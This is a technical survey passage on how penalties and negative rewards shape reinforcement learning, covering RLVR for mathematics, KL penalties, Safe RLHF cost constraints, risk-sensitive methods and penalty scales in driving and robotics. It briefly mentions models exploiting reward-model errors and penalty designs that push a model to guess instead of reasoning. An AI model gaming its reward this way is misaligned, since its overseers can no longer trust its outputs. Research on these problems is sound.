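| Training | MATH: 1 try | MATH: 256 tries | AIME 2025: 1 try | AIME 2025: 256 tries | AMC23: 1 try | AMC23: 256 tries |
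|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both, right answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Penalizing wrong answers without rewarding right ones gave nearly the same accuracy as GRPO. It also preserved the model's original ability to solve almost every MATH problem within 256 tries, which training on right answers reduced. The AIME differences at 256 tries are small. The 2025 competition had 30 problems, so the gap between 50.0% and 53.3% is one problem.

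The second model was Qwen3-4B, with its mode for reasoning at length before answering switched off. On MATH, training on wrong answers alone reached 94.0% on one try and 98.0% within 64 tries, compared with 93.9% and 98.2% for GRPO. The untrained model scored 94.5% and 97.8% with its reasoning mode on, so the penalties probably brought out an ability that the model already had. Training on right answers alone did not, and it made the model worse on MATH and AMC23 when it had many tries.

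### What happens to each token

Zhu and colleagues explain these results by how one update changes the model's *logits*, the scores from which it calculates next-token probabilities. In their simplified analysis, if a wrong answer contains a token to which the model gave probability π, the update lowers that token's logit in proportion to π(1 − π) and raises the logit of every other token v in proportion to π × π(v), where π(v) is the probability the model gave v.

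For example, a model might assign a probability of 50% to "6", 30% to "7", 15% to "2" and 5% to all other tokens combined. If it samples "6" and is penalized because that answer is wrong, the update lowers the logit of "6" by 0.25. It raises the logit of "7" by 0.15, that of "2" by 0.075 and those of the other tokens by 0.025 in total. The largest increases go to the alternatives that were already most likely.

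Rewarding a right answer, unlike penalizing a wrong one, lowers the logits of the alternatives. If the model picks "7" and it is right, the logit of "7" rises by 0.21 and all the others fall, including those of any tokens that would have led to another valid solution. Over many updates, this makes the model settle on a few methods.

The factor 1 − π also protects ordinary language. If the model gave a token 99% probability, as it might for the second half of a common word, a penalty hardly changes that probability. In PPO and GRPO, the update for the chosen token is proportional to about 1 − π instead of π(1 − π). This still protects near-certain tokens, but penalties cause large downward updates for rare ones.

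Ordinary training combines both effects, and the narrowing can outweigh the other effect. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) found that RLVR steadily raised accuracy on one try, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, but after about 300 updates Pass@256 had fallen below that of the model before RLVR.

### When negative updates break the model

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models. Their baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that trains on both right and wrong answers. They concluded that training on either kind alone harms reasoning.

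| Model | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Got worse | Got worse |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Learned to guess without reasoning | No steady progress, then garbled text |

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Tang and colleagues also found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong answers worked about as well as DAPO when the model had 32 tries at each problem. Zhu and colleagues report that the performance of their version declined noticeably after hundreds of updates, while the version that gave right answers a weight of 0.1 did not decline. Tang and colleagues got their best results with a weight of 0.5. Both studies therefore support training on right and wrong answers together, with more weight on the wrong ones.

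The same token-level mechanism causes the garbled text. A penalty moves probability away from the chosen token but doesn't identify a better one. Some of that probability goes to irrelevant tokens, and this accumulates over many updates. The effect of rewarding a right answer, in contrast, is limited because a token's probability can't rise above 100%.

Zhu and colleagues argue that penalties also stop once the model no longer makes mistakes. But in their method, a problem the model can't solve produces eight penalties every time it comes up, whereas GRPO gives eight wrong answers an advantage of zero. These repeated penalties may be one reason training on mistakes alone eventually fails.

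PPO's clipping, which GRPO also uses, gives only partial protection. If other updates have raised the probability of a token in a wrong answer since the model wrote it, the penalty grows in proportion, without limit. With an advantage of −2.65 and a tenfold rise in probability, the token's term in the objective is −26.5. For a right answer, the usual 20% limit caps the term at 1.2 times the advantage. Early signs of trouble include a sudden rise in the randomness of the model's choices and answers that get longer without getting better.

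Some wrong answers are also more useful for training than others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes training a separate model to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers. This model received a reward of −1 for breaking the required format, because otherwise it could have produced wrong answers by making them unreadable. The researchers then trained other models to prefer correct solutions over these convincing wrong ones. This improved all three models they tested beyond what reinforcement learning had achieved, while using ordinary wrong answers did not do so consistently.

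### Penalties for length and format

A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, so training cuts off its output at a maximum length. Many recipes score an unfinished answer as wrong. *DAPO* (2025) points out that this adds noise, because the model may have been reasoning correctly when it was cut off. One alternative is to leave unfinished answers out of the update. Another, which *DAPO* calls soft overlong punishment, is a penalty that grows steadily as an answer approaches the limit.

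*ReSPO* (2026) and *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) apply this growing penalty to mathematics, *ConRub-Med* (2026) to medical questions and *ReToolSQL* (2026) to database queries. The values for *DAPO* itself are those given in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026).

| Recipe | Right | Wrong | Length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | +1 | −1 | Grows to −1 |
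| *ReSPO*, largest runs | +1 | −1 | Starts at 4,096 tokens, −1 at 8,192 |
| *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* | +1 | −1, or −2 without a boxed final answer | Grows to −1 over the last 2,048 tokens |
| *ConRub-Med* | +1 for each criterion met | −1 for each criterion wrong, 0 if missing | Starts at 6,144 tokens, −1 at 8,192 |
| *ReToolSQL* | Weighted sum of six terms | No negative terms | Starts at 6,000 tokens, −0.5 at 8,000 |

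With the *ReSPO* values, a right answer at the length limit scores 0 and a short wrong one scores −1, so a right answer scores higher even when it is much longer. But a wrong answer at the limit scores −2, so a model that is unlikely to solve a problem does better to give up early and guess.

The penalty for a missing final answer strengthens this incentive. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, if the length limit cuts off a response before its final boxed answer, the response scores −3, made up of −2 for the missing box and −1 for length. A quick guess scores −1 at worst. The recipe has no separate reward for declining to answer, so the model should always put something in the box.

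A heavy format penalty also weakens the signal about correctness. Suppose a group has four right answers, three wrong ones and one unfinished one. If the unfinished answer scores −1 like the wrong ones, both it and the wrong answers get an advantage of −1. If it scores −3, its advantage is −1.98, but the three wrong answers get only −0.54. This shifts the emphasis of training from correctness toward finishing, which may be worthwhile early on, when many answers have no readable result, but less so later.

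Evidence on the length penalty is mixed. *VL Norm* (2025) tested both of *DAPO*'s remedies on a number puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model, and neither helped. Leaving out unfinished answers led to the longest answers. The growing penalty led to the shortest, which limited exploration and performance. A designer could start the penalty closer to the length limit so that it affects fewer sound answers.

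GRPO's standard formula also contains a hidden incentive for longer wrong answers. It averages the update over the tokens in each answer, so each token in a longer wrong answer receives a smaller penalty. An advantage of −1 becomes −0.001 per token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens and −0.000125 in one of 8,000. Dr. GRPO removes this averaging and the division by the standard deviation, and in tests it made a small Qwen model's wrong answers much shorter. An engineer who sees wrong answers growing longer should check for this averaging before adding a length penalty.

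All the values in the table come from research papers, mostly on openly available models. They show which penalties researchers consider reasonable, but they are weak evidence of the rewards used to train commercial assistants.

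## Constraints and risk measures in language-model training

A program can mark a mathematics answer but can't reliably judge whether a reply is helpful or harmful, so engineers train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer, and use its score as the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reward models make mistakes, and training a language model for a high score tends to exploit those mistakes. The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

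### The penalty on drift

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard objective as the average of

r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, code often estimates the penalty token by token:

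β × (log π(token) − log π_ref(token))

With β = 0.04, the penalty is 0.064 for choosing a token whose probability has risen from 10% to 50%, and −0.064 for choosing one whose probability has fallen from 50% to 10%. The penalty can therefore act as a bonus for individual tokens, but its average over the model's own choices is never negative.

The ideal policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If one response scores 1 point more than another, its odds relative to the other rise 7.4-fold at β = 0.5 and about 22,000-fold at β = 0.1, so a weak penalty permits very large changes from the reference policy.

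Engineers can also set a target for the divergence instead of fixing β. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) raise β by up to 2% per update when the divergence is above its target and lower it by up to 2% when it is below. This makes β work much like a Lagrange multiplier.

### Whether recent recipes keep it

Many recipes for training reasoning models have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* omits it because learning to reason at length takes a model far from its starting point anyway. *Magistral* (2025), which describes Mistral's reasoning models, reports that the policy drifted substantially even with the penalty, so keeping a reference copy wasn't worth the extra computation. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits it because two graphics processors didn't have enough memory for both the policy and the reference copy.

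The penalty can also hold training back. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a second stage of training with β = 0.001. The penalty pulled the model back towards the original reference until the divergence was almost zero, and scores on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition stopped improving much. The released models therefore used β = 0. Updating the reference at the start of the second stage might have avoided the problem.

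Other recipes keep the penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, found good results both with and without it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the penalty's strength by subject and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty made GRPO's errors grow during training when rewards were rare and came only at the end. That penalty measured drift from the policy that had just generated the answers, not from an older starting model.

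Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, explain why the choice of reference matters. Suppose a model gives three responses with probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, and their rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0. One exact policy-gradient update with a step size of 1 raises the average reward from 0.82 to 0.83, but lowers the probability of the best response to 9.7%, because the second-best response gains more. They prove that in some tasks this continues until the best response is extremely rare and learning almost stops.

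A fixed reference doesn't prevent this, because the penalty must be weak enough to let the model improve, and a weak penalty pulls the model back strongly only after the best response has nearly disappeared. The proposed solution is to reset the reference repeatedly to the latest policy. The penalty can then be strong, because it limits how far the policy moves in each stage of training, not how far it moves in total. The proofs cover simplified models, but they suggest that engineers should try resetting the reference before dropping the penalty.

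### Separate scores for help and harm

A single reward model has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness in one number. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Safe RLHF*. Crowdworkers ranked responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled each response safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm. *Safe RLHF* trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model was meant to give harmful responses a cost above zero and harmless ones a cost below zero.

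Training then used a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average cost below a limit. Dai and colleagues applied the method in three rounds to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Before the second and third rounds, researchers searched for prompts that still produced harmful replies and added them to the training data.

The share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters also found the final model more helpful. It gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness over Alpaca-7B, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

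Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed penalties per unit of cost, from 0.01 to 100. Penalties of 0.5 or less, or of 5 or more, improved one quality but worsened the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as the multiplier. This is only modest evidence for the multiplier, because the best fixed penalty may be one they didn't test, such as a value between 2 and 5.

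Dai and colleagues first applied the constraint to every response, then relaxed it to a limit on the average because the stricter version was too hard to enforce. Like any limit on an average, the relaxed constraint can allow rare, severe harm. For example, nine harmless responses with a cost of −2 each can offset one very harmful response with a cost of +18.

### What followed Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that handle images as well as text. It includes the KL penalty in both the reward and the cost and divides the combined update by 1 + λ, so the penalty's strength stays the same when λ changes, provided both carry it with the same weight. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives each of several requirements its own multiplier, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed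 penalty.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights. It also describes two methods that address the weakness of relying on averages. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the model meets its safety limit, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs.

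Much of this research uses small models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a version of the constraint on a model with 70 million parameters, a hundredth the size of Alpaca-7B. Such experiments don't establish whether any company trains a commercial assistant with this constraint. The evidence that companies use the KL penalty is stronger, since DeepSeek describes using it in a model it released.

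### Training on the worst completions

Chaudhary and colleagues replaced the average return with an approximation of conditional value at risk (CVaR). In each update, they scored a batch of completions, kept those with the lowest returns and trained the model on them with PPO. They gradually reduced the share kept from the whole batch to the chosen risk level α, as in the schedule of Greenberg and colleagues. They started training from a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text.

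In one task, the model had to continue a film review in a positive tone, even if the review began as a complaint. In the other two, it had to continue online text without being toxic. The table gives average scores (higher is better) on the most negative or toxic prompts, with GPT-2 as the starting model.

| Training | Film reviews | Jigsaw comments | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
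| Supervised fine-tuning | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

The film-review result is the least certain, because scores varied widely between the three training runs. The risk-averse model was also slightly less fluent. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed sample of text, was 47.4, compared with 44.3 for ordinary RLHF. With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the risk-averse version again scored higher on difficult film reviews (−1.11 against −1.51), but in a single run.

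These averages cover the hardest prompts, not the worst completions, so a model could score well on them and still occasionally write something toxic after a harmless prompt. Selecting the lowest returns from a mixed batch has the same bias, because most of those returns probably come from difficult prompts.

### Choosing the risk level at run time

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the tail separately for each prompt, as the worst share α of the responses the model might give. It also makes α an input to the model, so a user can ask for more caution in medical advice than in creative writing without switching models.

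A small network converts α into weights for five sets of extra parameters, which add about 1% to the model's size. A second network predicts the threshold below which a response counts as part of the tail. Training used α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the main tests used values in between. The table shows results for a 70-million-parameter model, and higher scores are better.

| Model | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
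|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Untrained, risk level stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Trained only at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained only at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Trained separately for each column | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model nearly matched models trained separately for each risk level. On harmlessness, however, the model trained only at α = 0.1 also nearly matched them, so a user would have gained little from relaxing the setting. The trade-off was clearer on film reviews, where the most cautious model scored 0.79 instead of 0.90 on the worst 80%, but the standard deviation between runs was at least 0.2. Liu and colleagues also tested larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters.

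### Giving rare successes more weight

When a model practises mathematics, a wrong answer does no harm, and a rare right answer may reveal a method worth learning. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, therefore use exponential utility to make training risk-seeking. Their method, RS-GRPO, replaces GRPO's advantage with

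advantage = (1/β) × (exp(βr) / group mean of exp(βr) − 1)

Here β controls risk sensitivity, not the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose one answer in eight is right, with a reward of 1, and the others score 0. At β = 2, exp(βr) is 7.39 for the right answer and 1 for each wrong one, so the group mean is 1.80. The right answer's advantage is ½ × (7.39/1.80 − 1), or +1.55, and each wrong answer's is ½ × (1/1.80 − 1), or −0.22. The table compares these advantages with those obtained by subtracting the group's mean reward.

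| Right answers in eight | Mean subtracted: right | Mean subtracted: wrong | β = 2: right | β = 2: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.88 | −0.13 | +1.55 | −0.22 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.38 | −0.38 |
| 7 | +0.13 | −0.88 | +0.06 | −0.42 |

Training shifts towards problems the model rarely solves. A negative β has the opposite effect and makes the same formula risk-averse. At β = −2, for example, a single wrong answer among seven right ones gets −1.55.

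Jiang and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With only two possible rewards, that division would cancel the effect of β, just as it cancels the effect of the size of a penalty for wrong answers.

Risk-seeking can also stop a good response from crowding out the best one. In the example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, the same update at β = 4 slightly raises the probability of the best response instead of lowering it. At β = 2 it still falls a little. Larger values aren't always better, because they eventually slow learning. Jiang and colleagues recommend β = 2 for language models. These are their average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

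| Model | GRPO, 1 try | RS-GRPO, 1 try | GRPO, 32 tries | RS-GRPO, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.4 | 21.3 | 37.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.6 | 28.6 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.7 | 30.3 | 48.1 | 53.1 |

The gains are larger with 32 tries, as expected from a method that rewards variety. The method also made the model less reliable on some easy problems. For the 7B model, 3% of problems were always solved under GRPO but only most of the time under the new method, while the reverse was true for 1%.

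### Concentrating on hard problems

In *RiskPO*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also want more exploration, but they call their method risk-averse. It groups answers to five different questions into a bundle and scores each bundle from 0 to 5. The lowest-scoring 20% of bundles get extra weight in the update, and the highest-scoring 20% have no direct effect on it.

Suppose the thresholds for these groups are scores of 1 and 4, and the lowest group counts double. A bundle's advantage is then −5 for a score of 0, −3 for 1, −2 for 2, −1 for 3 and zero for 4 or 5. No advantage is positive, so the method trains the model by making the answers in weak bundles less likely. This may preserve variety for the same reason that training only on wrong answers does.

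With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RiskPO averaged 46.65% on six difficult mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.87% for DAPO and 40.41% for GRPO. On the 2025 AIME, it led DAPO by one problem out of 30. On two easier benchmarks, RiskPO averaged 68.25% and GRPO 66.55%. Without bundling, RiskPO's average fell to 65.80%, so the risk measure alone was evidently not enough to beat GRPO there.

Bundling ensures that a question the model never solves still produces an update. But that update depends only on how the other four answers turned out, so it can't show which wrong answer came closest.

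Ren and colleagues also tested a risk-seeking version of RiskPO, which improved faster for about 50 updates and then stalled at 54% on the MATH benchmark, while the risk-averse version reached 56%. This is compatible with the results of RS-GRPO. The risk-seeking version favours bundles with high scores, which tend to contain easy questions, whereas RS-GRPO favours the best answers to the same question, which matters most when the question is hard.

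Whether a "risk-sensitive" method makes a model more cautious therefore depends on what it compares (answers, prompts or bundles) and which end of the scores it gives more weight.

### When the score is wrong

Tail measures depend heavily on the accuracy of the lowest scores. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) points out that CVaR can give an outcome up to 1/α times its ordinary weight. Suppose a reward model scores 1% of responses 10 points too low, perhaps because they quote an insult to criticise it. The average falls by 0.1, but CVaR at α = 0.05 can fall by 2, and training then focuses most on responses that were harmless.

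The opposite error is harder to notice. If a harmful response gets a high score, it never enters the tail, and a smaller α makes no difference.

Ni and Lai studied an adversary who flips some of the human preference labels. In their bound on the learner's total loss, halving α doubles the term for flipped labels but raises the main term for ordinary learning by only about 41%. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons where the reward estimate is uncertain. This reduced losses in their experiments, but their analysis assumes a much simpler reward than a language model's.

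The cost models in use are wrong often enough for such errors to occur. The unified cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.83% of test responses correctly as safe or unsafe, so it misclassified about one in seven. Liu and colleagues use a cost model from the same project for their harmlessness scores. A separate language model, used as a judge, broadly confirmed their ranking of the methods, but they acknowledge that human evaluation is still needed. Before lowering α, an engineer should have people read a sample of the lowest-scoring responses to check whether they are really the worst, and a random sample of the rest to look for harm that the cost model missed.

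## How common and how large negative signals are

How common negative signals are in reinforcement learning depends on where one counts them. *Shape Your Body* (2026), which trains legged robots in simulation, uses a reward with 4 positive terms and 19 penalties. Its code replaces any negative subtotal with zero and then adds a small bonus, so the robot never receives a negative reward. The updates still make some actions less likely, because they depend on whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. Four figures can therefore describe the same system: how many reward terms are negative, how large the largest penalty is, how much of it remains in the update, and how often the trained robot still incurs it.

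### How many rewards include a penalty

The most detailed count available covers a single driving simulator. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed around 100 papers that used CARLA and listed the terms in their rewards. Adding up the entries in their tables, which sort 99 papers by algorithm, gives these totals:

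| Feature | Papers out of 99 |
|---|---|
| At least one term that the review describes as a penalty | 87 |
| A collision penalty | 72 |
| An episode that ends at a collision | 57 |
| Either a collision penalty or such an ending | 82 |
| A reward for reaching the goal | 26 |

Ten of the 12 papers without a listed penalty don't appear in the table of reward terms, so the true share with a penalty may be higher than 87 in 99. Collision penalties are almost three times as common as goal rewards, but the rewards aren't necessarily mostly negative. Fifty-nine papers have a speed term, which may reward the car for holding the right speed or penalise it for driving faster or slower.

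No comparable count seems to exist for robots. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), a review, describes a weighted sum of rewards and penalties as a common approach and says that no general rules exist for choosing the terms. Published examples have many more penalties than rewards. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (2026) lists six task rewards and at least 15 penalties, and *HORIZON* has 11 penalties among 14 terms. Such counts depend partly on how the designer divides up the reward. In *Bridging the Gap* (2026), the reward for Unitree's G1 humanoid penalises knee torque and ankle torque separately, with the same weight, so one idea is counted as two penalties.

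Standard benchmarks have the same problem, because the sign of their rewards is often a convention. In Mountain Car, a learner drives an underpowered car up a hill. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recounts that the task originally had a reward for reaching the goal, and that a later version gave −1 per step instead. Both versions favour speed. With the step penalty, reaching the goal in 100 steps rather than 150 raises the return from −150 to −100. With a goal reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, it raises the return from about 0.22 to about 0.37. Tomasik's *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) describes some maze tasks with only zero and positive rewards, others with mixed signs, and a pole-balancing task that gives 0 until the pole falls and then −1.

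A general census of reward functions doesn't appear to exist either. It would need a rule for what counts as one case. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run with 2,201,439 tasks in 147 environments. Counting papers would give that run the same weight as a study of a single maze, while counting tasks would make it outnumber the entire CARLA literature. The census would also need a way to recognise two versions of the same task, as well as every reward's formula, weights, time step and ending conditions, which authors often leave out. Even then, it would describe only the rewards designers wrote. Measuring what learners received would require logs of rewards and advantages from the training runs.

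### The worst penalty beside a successful return

Designers mostly set penalty sizes by hand, without a common scale. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that existing vehicle standards don't define safety in a way designers could turn into a reward. Some driving papers use a fixed collision penalty, while others increase it with speed or damage.

Collision penalties can differ greatly between papers. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses a penalty of 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the car's speed in m/s. This is 500 for a stationary car and 36,500 at the top speed of 6 m/s. In *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the collision penalty is 200 at any speed, and the car receives a reward equal to its speed in m/s at every step. At just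 under 8 m/s, about 25 steps of this reward offset the penalty. Another term deducts 200 for every step on which a collision is close, so two such steps deduct more than the collision penalty.

The next table compares the largest penalty for a single event or step with the undiscounted return of a successful episode. Cells are empty where the episode's length or number of goals is unknown. The G1 figure is correct only if the code multiplies its fall weight of −200 by a step of 0.02 seconds, as Isaac Lab does.

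| System | Largest penalty | Successful return | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn in the audit by Knox and colleagues | 10 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| Roundabout in the same audit | 10 | 1,225 | 0.008 |
| Cornelisse and colleagues, GPUDrive | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, at 15 m/s | 2.5 | About 2 | About 1.25 |
| GIGAFLOW, at 15 m/s | 4.5 | | |
| *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* | 200 | | |
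| *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving*, at 6 m/s | 36,500 | 0 at best | Undefined |
| Unitree G1, walking | 4 | About 18 | About 0.22 |
| GT Sophy at Sarthe, one step against a wall at 200 km/h | 400 | | |
| AlphaZero | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TruthRL | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The left turn and the roundabout have the same penalty, but their ratios differ by a factor of about 1,500. The ratios for language models are closer together because each answer gets one of a few possible scores.

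Adding a constant to every reward changes the ratio even when it doesn't change the task. The ratio is also undefined if a perfect drive scores zero, as in the planning paper, where every term is zero or negative. Dividing the penalty by the difference in total reward between succeeding and doing nothing is more reliable, at least when the two episodes are equally long. In the planning paper, a car that stands still loses 4 per step, so over 100 steps the difference is 400, and the penalty for a collision at top speed is 91 times that. For the left turn, the figure is 10/1.8, or about 5.6.

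### What reaches the update

Clipping can remove every negative reward without removing negative signals. In *Shape Your Body*, perfect tracking earns 3.1 per step late in training, before the code multiplies by the time step. If the robot's body parts then collide with each other in two places, a penalty of 4 lowers the subtotal to −0.95. The code replaces this with zero and adds the bonus, which gives a reward of +0.05. But at γ = 0.99, a critic that expects perfect tracking to continue predicts a return of 310. The temporal-difference error is therefore

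0.05 + 0.99 × 310 − 310 = −3.05

Without clipping it would have been −4, so clipping has removed only about a quarter of the signal.

Common PPO code can rescale the numbers twice more. It may first divide rewards by a running estimate of the standard deviation of returns and cut off anything beyond a limit such as ±10. With a standard deviation of 50, a penalty of 1,000 becomes 20, and the limit then halves it. This step doesn't change the sign of any reward. The code later normalises the advantages in each batch:

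Â ← (Â − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation + a tiny constant)

This step does change signs. For example, four actions might bring returns of 12, 10, 9 and 9 in states where the critic predicted 8. All four did better than predicted, with advantages of 4, 2, 1 and 1, and every reward could be positive. The advantages have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.22, so normalisation turns them into +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The update then lowers the probabilities of the last two actions.

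Normalised advantages sum to zero in every batch, so the negative ones carry as much total weight as the positive ones, however good the policy is and whatever the signs of the rewards. The numbers of negative and positive advantages can still be very unequal. If a share q of the actions leads to a crash and all the others have the same, higher advantage, each crash gets a normalised advantage of −√((1 − q)/q) and each other action gets +√(q/(1 − q)).

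| Share of actions that lead to a crash | Advantage of each crash | Advantage of each other action |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | +1 |
| 1% | −9.9 | +0.1 |
| 0.01% | −100 | +0.01 |

The size of the crash penalty cancels out here, as it does in GRPO with two possible rewards. A rare failure still produces one very large error, although many programs limit the overall size of each update. When successes are rare, the signs reverse and almost every action gets a slightly negative advantage.

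The critic's error at a crash grows in a similar way. If the critic correctly gives a crash probability q, and the penalty is P, the error when the crash happens is −(1 − q)P, leaving aside other rewards. At a penalty of 36,500, the error is −18,250 if the predicted probability was one in two, and about −36,460 if it was one in a thousand. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* reports that the magnitude of the values rises drastically near collisions. Its method learns two smoother quantities separately, one for efficient and comfortable driving and one for collision risk.

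In language-model training, the share of wrong answers can be much larger than the share of negative updates. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time gets 95% of its answers wrong. With GRPO and groups of eight, about 29% of its answers get a negative advantage. The other wrong answers get zero advantage because they fall in groups with no right answer. At a success rate of 50%, both shares are about half.

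Plyusov and colleagues weaken the signal from rare mistakes. They multiply all the advantages in a group by the share of wrong answers raised to an adjustable power. At a power of 1, a single wrong answer among eight gets an advantage of −0.33 instead of −2.65. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method raised the average share of mathematics problems solved within 256 tries from 64.1% to 70.3%. The method also gives less weight to the right answers in these groups, so the gain doesn't come from weaker penalties alone.

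### How often a trained system still fails

Some penalties continue after training. A robot can't walk without torque, so even a trained robot receives a small effort penalty at nearly every step. Penalties for falls, collisions and harmful answers usually become much rarer with training.

| System | Outcome | Before or early in training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUDrive | Car collides | Frequent | 0.38% |
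| Safe RLHF | Harmful response | 53.1% | 2.5% |
| TruthRL, with retrieved documents | Wrong answer | 43.5% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with GRPO | Wrong answer on MATH | 36.8% | 23.7% |
| AlphaZero in self-play | Loss, among decisive results | 50% | 50% |

Walking robots improve in the same way. Episodes last about 61 steps for the H1 humanoid early in training and about 980 steps for a trained G1.

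Most of these rates come from tests, and the learner may fail more often during training. *Avalon-M1* samples tasks with a curriculum that favours those on which the model is making progress. The model can't make progress on a task it always solves, so such a curriculum probably keeps failures common even as the model improves.

The penalty for each failure may also change during training. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) raises all penalty weights steadily from zero to their full values. If the robot's violations fell steadily from 100% to 10% of steps over the same period, the average penalty would start at zero, peak at 28% of the full penalty just after the halfway point, and end at 10%. Someone who looked only at the penalties would therefore think the robot was getting worse in the first half of training.

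Counting a policy's visible violations can also give a misleading picture of how often it was penalised. The red-light violations inspected in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* would not normally have triggered the penalty in training. The policy also committed many stop-sign violations, which the training reward didn't penalise.

### Could a negative signal be unpleasant?

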